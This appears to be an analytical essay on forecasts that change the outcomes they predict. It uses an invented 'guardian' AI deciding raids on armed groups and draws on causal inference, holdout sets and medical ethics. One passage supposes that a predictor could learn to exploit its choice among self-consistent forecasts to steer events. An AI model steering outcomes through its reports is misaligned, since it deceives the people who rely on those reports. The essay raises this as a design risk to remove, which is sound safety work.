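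In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin study forecasts that officials use to allocate help, such as hospital beds or job training. They point out that "this patient is high risk" could mean that the patient is in danger whatever the doctors do, or only if the doctors don't intervene. "Low risk" is ambiguous in the same way. Group A is high risk unless the guardian intervenes, and Group B is low risk unless the guardian intervenes.

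An ordinary statistical forecast has neither meaning, because it gives the risk if everybody proceeds as usual. That risk combines the outcomes of people who received help and people who didn't, in the proportions that past policy produced. Suppose the authorities used to raid half the groups of each kind, chosen at random. Then 22.5 percent of the groups like A attacked, and 52.5 percent of the groups like B. A predictor trained on this record would report 0.225 and 0.525, and both forecasts would be correct as long as the old policy continued. A guardian that mistook them for baseline risks would raid only the groups like B. With a hundred groups of each kind, this would lead to 135 attacks, the worst possible result, while raiding only the groups like A would lead to 15.

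### The baseline risk

The counterfactual oracle would report the baseline risk, which measures how much danger there is to remove. In the running example this is all the guardian needs. It raids groups like A because 0.40 is above the threshold, leaves groups like B alone because 0.10 is below it, and gets the best result.

But the guardian is lucky here, because the baseline doesn't reflect what a raid would do. If raids provoked groups like A as they provoke groups like B, the baseline would still be 0.40 and the guardian would still raid. The guardian can also choose badly when raids reduce risk. Suppose a raid on Group C lowers its risk from 0.35 to 0.33, and a raid on Group D lowers its risk from 0.25 to 0.01. The guardian raids groups like C, preventing 2 attacks per hundred raids, and ignores groups like D, where it would prevent 24.

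Evidence from social policy is mixed on whether the people at highest risk benefit most from help. In earlier work on Swiss employment records, Zezulka and Genin found that the workers most likely to stay unemployed had been less likely to get places on the most effective training programmes, although they stood to gain the most. Choosing people by baseline risk would work well there. But Sharma and Wilder (2024) argued from randomised trials that the benefit of help often does not rise steadily with predicted risk.

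A baseline forecast is enough when everybody already knows what the response will do. People can use a weather forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella because they know what umbrellas do, and because umbrellas don't change the weather. The effects of a raid are not known in advance, and a raid can change the outcome being forecast.

The guardian also has to specify what "doing nothing" means. Suppose Group A's risk is 0.40, partly because the group fears the guardian, and would be 0.20 if no guardian existed. The right baseline for deciding whether to raid the group today is 0.40, since the group fears the guardian whether or not the raid happens. The right baseline for deciding whether to have a guardian at all is 0.20.

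### A forecast for each action

An *action-conditional forecast* gives a separate probability for each action the guardian might take, including doing nothing, so it is clear whether each probability assumes a raid. According to these forecasts, a raid would lower Group A's risk by 35 percentage points and raise Group B's by 85.

Zezulka and Genin recommend this kind of forecast, which they call a projection. They argue that, besides helping one person decide, it gives people with different values numbers they can all use. Suppose one official wants to prevent every possible attack and another thinks a raid does a quarter as much harm as an attack. The first would raid groups like A, C and D, and the second would raid only groups like A. The officials can see that they agree about A and B and disagree about C and D because they weigh the harm of a raid differently.

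A list of recommended raids would hide this, and so would forecasts that the modellers had adjusted to produce good decisions. Zezulka and Genin show the danger of adjusted forecasts with an invented example about Austrian job centres. Modellers who want to help unemployed women know that caseworkers in Graz favour applicants at moderate risk, so they label more women as moderate risk. The caseworkers notice the shift, stop trusting the estimates and start giving places to people labelled low risk, who are more often men. Commanders who found out that a guardian's predictor exaggerated some risks to get them to act might discount its accurate warnings too.

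Action-conditional forecasts are harder to get right than ordinary ones, because only one of the possible actions is taken in each case. Zezulka and Genin concede that statistical methods struggle to project the effects of actions that nobody has tried, and some philosophers of science prefer ordinary forecasts for this reason. A guardian against unprecedented catastrophes would often consider untried actions.

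The disclosure effect also remains. Zezulka and Genin assume that reporting the two numbers affects which action people choose, but not what each action would do. They describe two ways this could fail in a hospital. Doctors who hear that a patient will do well after admission might become complacent, or a patient might overhear a forecast and be too alarmed to respond well to treatment. They rule these cases out by assuming that different people decide on the treatment and give it, and that the forecasts are either private or sensitively communicated. The first assumption fails for a guardian, because it both decides on raids and carries them out. The second is doubtful, because the guardian's targets are trying to find out what it expects of them.

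Suppose that groups like A learn the guardian's forecasts and know that it raids whenever a raid lowers the risk. Suppose also that, of the groups that expect a raid, half attack before it arrives and the rest behave as before.

| What the guardian does | Attacks per 100 groups like A |
|---|---|
| Raids without the groups expecting it | 5 |
| Convinces the groups that it will never raid them | 40 |
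| Raids groups that expect it | 52.5 |
| Calls off the raids after the groups have come to expect them | 70 |

If the guardian publishes 0.40 and 0.05, the groups expect raids and both numbers become wrong. The correct forecasts are now 0.70 without a raid and 0.525 with one. These remain correct after publication, because a raid still lowers the risk and the groups still expect one. Yet they lead to 52.5 attacks per hundred, more than if the guardian had credibly renounced raids. The guardian chooses the better action at each decision, but by then the groups' fear of raids has already raised the risk.

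The guardian can deal with this by treating what it announces as part of the action. It would ask separately about a secret raid, a raid after publishing the forecasts, and a public promise not to raid, and would get 0.05, 0.525 and 0.40. If it couldn't keep its forecasts secret, the promise would be better than publishing and raiding, although it would work only if the groups believed it.

Publishing the forecasts for Group B has a different drawback, because other groups would learn that the guardian leaves alone any group it expects to react violently. A group like A could then protect itself by getting the predictor to forecast that the group would react violently to raids.

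### A forecast that survives its own release

A consistent forecast accounts for the response to it. It suits people who have to live with the outcome but don't choose the response. A hospital near groups like B needs to prepare for 95 attacks per hundred if the guardian is going to raid them, even though the raids cause most of the attacks. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a price forecast, which should match the price after traders have seen the forecast.

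A consistent forecast is much less useful for the guardian's own decisions. Group A has no consistent forecast, and Group B has two. Bengio and colleagues would accept a rule that prefers the lower predicted probability of harm, which would pick 0.10 for Group B. But applying the rule requires knowing the risk with and without a raid, and a guardian that knew both could compare the actions directly.

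A forecaster can also make a forecast consistent by making the response worse. Zezulka and Genin show this with an example based on work by Gregory Cooper and colleagues in 1997 on pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. A model trained on hospital records rated patients with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. If doctors used the model to decide whom to send home, they would send home patients with asthma, and more of them would die.

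If the forecaster publishes a low estimate, doctors send these patients home and their risk turns out to be high, whereas a high estimate leads to intensive care and their risk turns out to be low. To publish a correct number, the forecaster has to find a middling one that makes the doctors hesitate, so that the patients get middling care and have middling outcomes. The forecast of 0.26 for Group A under graded raids is the same kind of compromise.

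Philosophers of science have long argued that forecasters should consider the consequences of being wrong. Zezulka and Genin point out that this advice doesn't help here, because the forecasts of 0.26 and, for Group B, 0.95 are both right and still cause harm.

### A set of values instead of one number

When several forecasts are consistent, someone or something has to choose between them, and a predictor might learn to use that choice to influence events. A proposal in a 2026 preprint would remove this choice. The predictor would report a *credal set* (a set of probabilities), and a four-part rule fixed in advance would determine which set.

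1. **The reaction to a set.** For each set C that the predictor might announce, f(C) is the true probability of the event after people have responded to it. If C contains a single number p, then f(C) is g(p), the ordinary reaction function. If C is empty, the predictor has given no answer, and f(C) is the probability that follows from its silence.
2. **Strong self-consistency.** People might respond to the whole set, to some part of it or to nothing at all. For example, a newspaper might quote only the highest value. Work out the true probability that would follow in each of these cases. The set is strongly self-consistent if those probabilities, taken together, are exactly the values in the set.
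3. **The least fixed point.** Start with the empty set and work out the probability that follows from silence. Put it in the set, work out the reaction to every part of the new set, add any new values, and continue. The set can only grow, since a larger set contains every part of a smaller one. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest strongly self-consistent set exists, and the predictor reports that set.
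4. **The even-handed variant.** Start instead with the probability that follows from silence and every single forecast that is consistent. Report the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains all of them.

Unlike the proof that a consistent forecast exists, this one doesn't require people to respond smoothly, so it still holds when there is a raid threshold. If nobody responds to forecasts, as with a comet, the answer is the ordinary single probability.

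The sets can be awkward to report because they may have gaps. In the preprint's example, a startup founder's prospects depend on the forecast. The consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the probability is 0.4 if the founder hears nothing. The least fixed point covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated values up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the search starts at 0.4 and moves down towards 0.1. The even-handed variant gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. One way to avoid gaps is to allow only intervals, filling in everything between the lowest and highest values.

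Guardians and raids don't appear in the preprint, so the following figures for Groups A and B are new. They come from applying the preprint's rules to the invented risks, on the assumption that the guardian doesn't raid when the predictor gives no answer.

For Group A, the risk is 0.40 if no forecast is announced. Announcing 0.40 leads to a raid, which lowers the risk to 0.05, so the interval grows to [0.05, 0.40]. Whatever part of this interval the guardian responds to, it either raids, making the risk 0.05, or doesn't, leaving it at 0.40. Both values are already in the interval, so the search stops. The even-handed variant gives the same answer because there are no consistent single forecasts to add.

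For Group B, silence and announcing 0.10 both lead to a risk of 0.10, so the least fixed point is 0.10 alone. The even-handed variant starts with both 0.10 and 0.95 and gives [0.10, 0.95].

The rule therefore still leaves people to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one, which the preprint acknowledges is a real modelling decision. What the guardian does without a forecast matters just as much. If it raided whenever it had no forecast, the answer for Group A would still be [0.05, 0.40], but the smallest answer for Group B would be 0.95 alone. The builders would have to settle both matters in advance, which is at least better than leaving them to the predictor.

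The interval for Group A is wide because the outcome depends on the response. Readers may take the width as a sign that the predictor is unsure, but it knows both of Group A's risks exactly. Even when a single correct forecast exists, the interval may not shrink to it. Under graded raids, 0.26 is a consistent forecast for Group A, but the answer is still about [0.14, 0.40] if an announced interval never provokes a response outside the range that its individual values would provoke.

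To act on an interval, the guardian needs a new rule. The preprint suggests one for the Scientist AI guardrail, which would compare the top of the interval with its limit and could release an answer, withhold it or refer the case elsewhere. A guardian that raided whenever the top of the interval reached 0.30 would raid groups like A, with good results. It would leave groups like B alone under the smallest answer but raid them under the even-handed one, and raiding them leads to 95 attacks per hundred. Using the top of the interval is cautious when deciding whether to release information, but not when deciding whether to carry out a raid that might provoke an attack.

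A person deciding the unclear cases would not do much better. Suppose another group has Group A's risks reversed, 0.05 if left alone and 0.40 after a raid. Its consistent forecasts are 0.05 and 0.40, so the even-handed answer is [0.05, 0.40], the same as for Group A. But a raid would prevent 35 attacks per hundred groups like Group A and cause 35 per hundred groups like this one. The person would need to know which end of the interval goes with the raid, and action-conditional forecasts give the same two numbers with that information included.

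### Whether the baseline describes the wrong world

The preprint also contains an argument against asking counterfactual questions at all. People consult an oracle to help them decide what to do. A forecast made as if nobody would hear it describes a situation that ends as soon as somebody reads it, and it leaves out the effects of the answer itself.

This is a good objection for readers who can't influence the guardian's response. A hospital near groups like A might use the baseline forecast and prepare for 40 attacks per hundred groups. If the guardian then raided the groups, only 5 per hundred would attack, and most of the preparation would be wasted. The hospital needs a forecast that accounts for what the guardian is going to do.

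The guardian, by contrast, is deciding what to do. It raids groups like A because 40 in a hundred would attack otherwise. To decide, it has to compare what would happen if it acts with what would happen if it doesn't, even though the second outcome won't occur if it acts. The Scientist AI guardrail similarly compares releasing an answer with withholding it.

The set-valued proposal is an alternative to asking the counterfactual question, but it still depends on the answer. The search for the smallest set starts from the probability of the outcome if the predictor gave no forecast, and every strongly self-consistent set contains that probability. For a guardian that does nothing without a forecast, that probability is the baseline risk.

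The objection does show that a baseline forecast alone is not enough. A guardian that knows only the 0.40 figure doesn't know what a raid would do, and the public might mistake that figure for a prediction of what will happen. The guardian should ask for the risk under each action, including any announcement it would make. If it publishes a forecast, it should publish only the one for the action it has chosen.

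This leaves the problem of how the predictor could know the risks of actions the guardian doesn't take. The preprint lists a version of this problem as an open question, since outcomes can only test the report the predictor actually made.

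## Testing forecasts by sometimes not acting on them

A guardian that raids every group with a forecast of 0.30 or more never learns the baseline risk of those groups. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes people can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the standard example, bail. Courts want to know whether a defendant would commit a crime if released, but nobody can find out once a judge detains the defendant.

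The payments company Stripe has the same difficulty with fraud, because it never learns whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. A PyData conference programme's summary of a talk about Stripe's system explains that models trained only on the payments that went through would "forget" how to detect fraud. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that people whom experts find very easy to classify as needing action never appear in the data, so a model can only extrapolate to them. For a guardian, these missing cases are the most important ones, because they are the groups that look most dangerous.

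### Why more of the same data does not help

Suppose 1,000 groups look alike on paper. The guardian raided 750 of them for reasons nobody recorded and left 250 alone, and 125 of those 250 attacked. The baseline risk is 12.5 percent if none of the raided groups would otherwise have attacked, and 87.5 percent if all of them would have. A record of ten million groups in the same proportions would give the same range.

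The proportions come from an example in *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026), which shows how an assumption can narrow such a range. The assumption limits how far the odds of an attack can differ between observed cases and hidden ones that look the same. If the odds differ by at most a factor of two, the hidden groups' risk lies between one third and two thirds, and the baseline for all 1,000 lies between 37.5 and 62.5 percent. The factor of two has to come from outside knowledge, because it can't be confirmed from the record. The method also needs some observed cases of every kind, and a guardian that raids every group above its threshold has none above it.

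### Giving every action a chance

The guardian violates a condition called *positivity*. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, define it as the assumption that every combination of relevant characteristics in a population has a non-zero probability of an action. To compare raiding with not raiding, the guardian needs both to be possible for every kind of group. Under the threshold rule, a group with a forecast of 0.40 has no chance of being left alone. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that hospitals often use similar rules, such as giving extra follow-up to every patient whose risk index is above 10. The usual statistical corrections don't apply under such rules.

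The guardian can restore positivity with a lottery. Before acting on a high forecast, it draws a random number and, with a small probability, does nothing. Each such case is a *withheld intervention*. The *inverse-probability estimate* of the baseline risk is

baseline risk ≈ (1/n) × the sum over all cases i of (1 − Aᵢ) × Yᵢ / wᵢ.

Here n is the number of cases, Aᵢ is 1 if the guardian raided case i and 0 if it did not, Yᵢ is 1 if an attack followed and 0 if none did, and wᵢ is the probability of leaving case i alone, fixed before the draw. Raided cases add nothing to the sum. A case with a 10 percent chance of being left alone counts ten times when the guardian leaves it alone, so on average it counts once.

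The weights matter when the guardian leaves some groups alone more often than others. Suppose there are 1,000 groups like A, which it leaves alone with probability 0.10. Another 1,000 groups have a baseline risk of 0.80, and it leaves these alone with probability 0.02. On average, it leaves alone 100 of the first kind, of which 40 attack, and 20 of the second, of which 16 attack. The raw attack rate among these 120 groups is 47 percent. Weighting each attack by the inverse of the group's probability of being left alone gives 40 × 10 + 16 × 50 = 1,200. Dividing by all 2,000 groups gives the true average of 60 percent.

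Stripe uses the same idea. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes how adding randomness to a live system lets engineers evaluate the current model correctly and collect unbiased training data for the next one. Mistakes are more serious for a guardian AI, because a wrong decision about an armed group can get people killed, while one about a card payment loses money.

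### What a lottery costs

If 1,000 groups like A each have a baseline risk of 0.40 and a risk of 0.05 after a raid, each group that the guardian leaves alone adds 0.35 expected attacks. If the guardian leaves m groups alone, its estimate of the baseline risk has a standard error (the typical size of an error from chance) of √(0.40 × 0.60/m).

A poor estimate can also lead to more attacks. Suppose the guardian will raid all of the next 1,000 groups like A if this year's estimate is 0.30 or more, and none of them otherwise. A wrong decision leads to 350 extra attacks.

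| Share left alone | Groups observed | Standard error | Extra attacks this year | Chance of wrongly stopping the raids | Expected extra attacks next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.15 | 3.5 | 17% | 59 | 62 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.07 | 17.5 | 5% | 19 | 36 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.05 | 35 | 1.5% | 5 | 40 |

The smallest lottery does the most harm of the three, because one time in six the guardian wrongly concludes from its ten observations that the raids don't work, and stops them. A sensible guardian wouldn't abandon a policy after ten observations, but then it would have allowed the 3.5 attacks and learned very little.

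Leaving groups like B alone prevents attacks rather than allowing them. If an exaggerating informant has led the guardian to forecast 0.95 for 1,000 such groups, leaving ten alone prevents about eight attacks. About one of the ten attacks, which would be practically impossible if the baseline probability were 0.95. A small lottery can therefore expose a very wrong forecast with little harm, while confirming a roughly correct one takes many more cases and allows more attacks. The guardian can't know beforehand which kind of forecast it is testing.

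The guardian doesn't have to give every case the same chance of being left alone. Mansouri ranks hidden outcomes by how much ambiguity each would remove per unit of cost, and tested the ranking on loans whose repayment was known but concealed from the method. Recovering about 16 percent of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61 percent of the ambiguity about large errors, compared with 16 percent for a random choice. These outcomes already existed, like a hospital patient's records at another hospital. No record exists of what a raided group would have done without the raid, so the guardian would have to choose before acting, by giving the most informative cases a higher chance of being left alone.

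Raided cases can also contribute a little evidence. Chen and colleagues use a randomised trial's untreated patients to estimate each person's risk without treatment and the effect of treatment, then reweight the treated patients to resemble an untreated population. In their tests on synthetic and real medical data, this picked the better of two models more often than using the untreated patients alone. The method gets more information from a lottery, but it still needs the lottery for those estimates. They also consider pausing an intervention for a while, which is simple but leaves its staff idle. A pause has a bigger drawback for a guardian, because adversaries would notice it. They can't exploit a lottery in the same way if they never learn the result of the draw.

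### Holdout sets in medicine

Hospitals that update their risk scores face a milder version of the guardian's choice. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose giving no score to a random group of patients, the *holdout set*. Doctors treat these patients according to ordinary practice, and the next version of the score is trained only on their data. This avoids the bias from retraining on patients whom the old score has already helped. Patients who received a score but no treatment could not serve as the holdout set, because the score influenced which patients went untreated.

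The size of the holdout set involves the same trade-off as the lottery. If N people are involved and n of them are in the holdout set, the total cost is

k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose score was trained on n others. As n grows, more people go without a score, but everybody else gets a better one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions a best size exists between the extremes.

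Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. They assume a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score refitted every five years, so N is 400,000. The best holdout set has about 10,271 women, or 2.6 percent, and the policy leads to an expected 8,172 cases. A second method gives 13,313 women and 8,164 cases, so the exact size of the set has little effect on the number of cases once it is large enough. Because the original patient data were not public, they used synthetic data to estimate how quickly the score improves.

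They also prove that if the underlying risks drift, the loss from a well-designed holdout strategy grows only as the two-thirds power of the population, while the loss from keeping an old score, or from retraining on altered data, grows at least in proportion to the population. Holdout sets therefore suit health systems with hundreds of thousands of patients better than a guardian with few cases. Under their assumption about how quickly a score improves with more data, the best holdout set grows with the square root of the population. Scaling the pre-eclampsia example down to 1,000 cases by this rule would put about 500 of them in the holdout set. That figure is unreliable, but it shows that testing in a small population requires holding out a large share of it.

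Women in the holdout set still see a doctor, who may prescribe aspirin anyway. A guardian could similarly pass some groups to the ordinary police without a forecast. This is easier to defend than doing nothing, but the guardian would learn the risk under ordinary policing, which may include some raids, instead of the baseline risk.

### Learning from ordinary records

The guardian wouldn't need to hold back from acting on any of its forecasts if it could learn their effects from the data it already has. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) works out when this is possible. The researchers record each person's characteristics, forecast and outcome, and train a second model to predict the outcome from the characteristics and the forecast. The second model is useful only if it can predict what would have happened under a different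 forecast.

In general, we can't use the record to separate the effect of a forecast from the effects of the characteristics it was based on. When a fixed formula turns characteristics into a forecast, two people with the same characteristics always get the same forecast, so a model that leaves out the forecast and attributes everything to the characteristics will fit the record just as well as the true explanation. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effects can be separated.

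1. **Forecasts contain some randomness.** People with the same characteristics then get different forecasts, as in the guardian's lottery. Small random changes reveal only the effects of small changes in the forecast.
2. **The forecasting formula is more complicated than the world.** Suppose that risk rises in a straight line with some characteristic x, and that the forecast adds to the risk in proportion to its size. If the forecast is x², any curve in the outcomes must come from the forecast. If the forecast is a straight line in x, the two effects merge and nobody can separate them.
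3. **Forecasts come in a few grades.** The risk from people's characteristics changes gradually, so a sudden jump where one grade gives way to the next must come from the grade.

Besides randomness, these results require the effect of a forecast to be *separable*, meaning that a given change in the forecast shifts everyone's risk by the same amount. Raids pacify groups like A and provoke groups like B, so a guardian that assumed separability would badly misjudge at least one of them. Without separability, the guardian can learn only the effect near the boundary between grades in the third situation.

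Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on census data with simulated responses. The second model kept its accuracy under a new forecasting formula when one of the conditions held, but including the forecast as an input made its predictions worse when none did. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) warns that even when giving a model its own prediction as an input greatly improves accuracy, a hospital that then uses the model to maximise accuracy may still treat too many patients or too few.

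### Substitutes for leaving a case alone

Few people would accept a guardian deciding at random whether to stop a group that seems to be building a nuclear weapon. The guardian could try to learn about such cases in other ways, but each relies on an assumption about what would have happened if it had not acted.

Sealed forecasts remove both the disclosure effect and the intervention effect. The predictor deposits a forecast with an auditor, who opens it after the deadline, and nobody who could influence the event reads it before then. Such forecasts are private in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense. The questions must concern events on which the guardian would not act, such as whether a foreign government will fall. An auditor with several hundred sealed forecasts could check calibration in the ordinary sense. But this tests general forecasting skill, so it is evidence about forecasts for raided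 groups only if the skill carries over to them. The evidence would be stronger if the predictor couldn't tell which of its forecasts the auditor was going to seal. Sealing a forecast about a group that the guardian raids anyway doesn't help, because the outcome reflects only the risk after a raid.

A guardian could also respond with less force instead of none. If risk falls in a straight line as raids intensify, groups like A attack with probability 0.225 after a half-strength raid and 0.05 after a full one, and extending the line to zero gives the baseline of 0.40. Half-strength raids limit the danger in any single case, but they lead to more attacks overall for the same precision. Extending a line magnifies chance errors, so matching the precision of 100 groups left alone takes about 300 half-strength raids, which lead to about 52 extra attacks instead of 35. The method also depends on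 the line being straight. If half-strength raids were nearly as effective as full ones and cut the risk to 0.10, the same calculation would put the baseline at 0.15, and the guardian would stop raiding groups even though 40 percent of them would then attack.

A guardian AI could run the lottery on less severe threats, such as arson plots, and use the results to judge forecasts of mass murder. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues regard holdout sets as easier to accept for conditions like tooth decay, where ordinary care is usually enough and a mistake is rarely grave. The lottery gives a baseline for arson. Applying it to mass murder assumes that the predictor makes similar mistakes about both, although the people, planning and evidence may all differ.

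The guardian can check forecasts of early warning signs before it has to act. Suppose the predictor thinks that half of the groups like A will buy explosives within a month, that 80 percent of the buyers will then attack, and that groups that don't buy will never attack. These figures give the baseline of 0.40. The guardian can check the first figure by waiting a month, if that delay is safe. It can't check the 80 percent, because it raids the buyers. If the correct figure were 20 percent, the baseline would be 0.10, but every forecast about purchases would still come true.

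The guardian can use its existing rule to compare cases just above and below the threshold for acting, as Dell and Querubin did with bombing in Vietnam. If it raids groups with forecasts above 0.30, and groups at 0.29 and 0.31 are otherwise alike, the difference in their attack rates measures the effect of raids on groups near the threshold. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends the method to models that change over time. If a hospital raises its treatment threshold from 10 to 15 percent, patients with a predicted risk of 12 percent are treated before the change but not after it. The method assumes that patients and doctors can't alter the model's inputs to influence treatment. Armed groups would have a strong reason to alter them, and the groups hiding just below the threshold might be the most capable ones. Even without manipulation,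 the comparison provides little evidence about how raids affect a group with a forecast of 0.90.

A similar comparison uses disagreement between decision-makers. If one judge releases defendants whom another would detain, researchers can learn from the first judge's cases what such defendants do when released, provided that the two judges receive similar cases. Several regional guardians with different thresholds for acting would preserve this source of evidence, which a single guardian applying one rule everywhere removes.

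Finally, the guardian could ask experts what would have happened if it had not acted. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment decisions hid whether they would have recovered. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain, and compares the model's predictions with experts' guesses for the rest. Agreement with the experts is evidence of accuracy only if the experts' guesses are good. Clinicians have seen many patients recover or fail to, but a guardian's analysts might never have seen a high-risk group that nobody raided.

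### Why rare catastrophes remain untested

For a rare event, the standard error of the estimated risk, as a fraction of that risk, is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of events during the test. To estimate a risk to within half its value, the guardian therefore has to let about four catastrophes happen, however rare they are. That takes about 400 cases left alone if one in a hundred would end in catastrophe, and 40,000 if one in ten thousand would.

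A lottery is better at exposing exaggerated forecasts. If the guardian forecasts a 0.30 risk of catastrophe for a kind of case whose true baseline risk is almost zero, leaving ten such cases alone will very probably produce no catastrophe. That result would occur only about 3 percent of the time if the forecast were right. But if the forecast is right, leaving the same ten cases alone leads to three catastrophes on average.

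The substitutes avoid the harm that not acting could allow by observing something else, but their assumptions are harder to check when the catastrophe is rare. There may be no smaller event that resembles an engineered pandemic, and nobody can let a group release a dangerous pathogen to measure how often having one leads to releasing it. Threshold comparisons fail because a guardian against catastrophes would probably act at a very low probability, perhaps one in a thousand, and almost every group just above or below that threshold would do nothing whether or not the guardian raided it. Agreement between several substitutes is better evidence than any one of them alone, but only if their assumptions are unlikely to fail together. A predictor that had never seen a particular kind of attack could do well on tests using sealed questions, arson and early warning signs and still misjudge that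 attack.

### The objection to withholding protection

The victims of the 35 extra attacks in the 10 percent lottery would be people whom the guardian could have protected and who never agreed to take part in a test. A doctor with an accurate score is likewise expected to use it for each patient. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, accept that a holdout set can violate this duty to the individual, but they argue that the alternatives also harm people. A health system can keep an ageing score, retrain it on data that the score has distorted, or use a holdout set. They argue that each choice violates some ethical principle, so the harms have to be weighed against each other.

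In the invented example, an average of 225 out of 1,000 groups like A attack each year if the guardian retrains annually on its own record. That falls to 85 if it leaves a random 10 percent alone, and to 50 if it keeps raiding every group because of the original forecast. Leaving groups alone at random is therefore justified only if the original forecast may be out of date or may have been wrong from the start, and acting on a false forecast could do great harm.

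Medical ethics usually allows randomised trials when doctors don't know which treatment is better (*equipoise*). Chislett and colleagues acknowledge that this justification usually doesn't apply to a holdout set, because hospitals adopt a score in the belief that it helps. A guardian may be in a better position than a hospital. Where nobody knows whether raids pacify a kind of group or provoke it, leaving some groups alone may save lives, as it does for groups like B, and it also spares harmless people a raid. This defence weakens as evidence accumulates, because once the guardian has good reason to think that raids on groups like A work, each further raid it withholds puts people at a known risk.

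Whether it is ethical to withhold a forecast also depends on how immediate the danger is. Chislett and colleagues contrast a Scottish score for the risk of emergency hospital admission within a year with an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that updates every 15 minutes. Withholding the score may be defensible, because the danger is not immediate and doctors consider many other things. Chislett and colleagues judge that withholding the alarm would be a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent. A forecast that an armed group might attack within the year falls somewhere between the two, and a forecast of an imminent attack is much closer to the sepsis alarm.

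Patients can consent to a hospital trial by volunteering, although volunteers rarely represent everybody else. Consent is harder to obtain when a guardian withholds a raid, because nobody can identify beforehand the people this endangers. Chislett and colleagues also discuss choosing whole hospitals or areas at random, so that everybody in one place receives the same care. If a guardian left whole cities unprotected and the choice leaked, those cities would attract attackers. Choosing individual cases by secret lottery avoids this and spreads the danger more evenly, but the public would then wrongly believe that the guardian acts on every serious warning. Announcing that the lottery exists, without revealing its draws, would be more honest, but plotters would know they had some chance of being left alone, which might weaken deterrence.

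Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider the case in which it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score. The cost k₁ is then infinite, no holdout set is worthwhile, and the health system has to use a score that it can't keep close to the best possible. Most people would put a nuclear attack on a city in this category, so a guardian would have to act on its forecasts of such attacks without ever testing their baseline risks directly.
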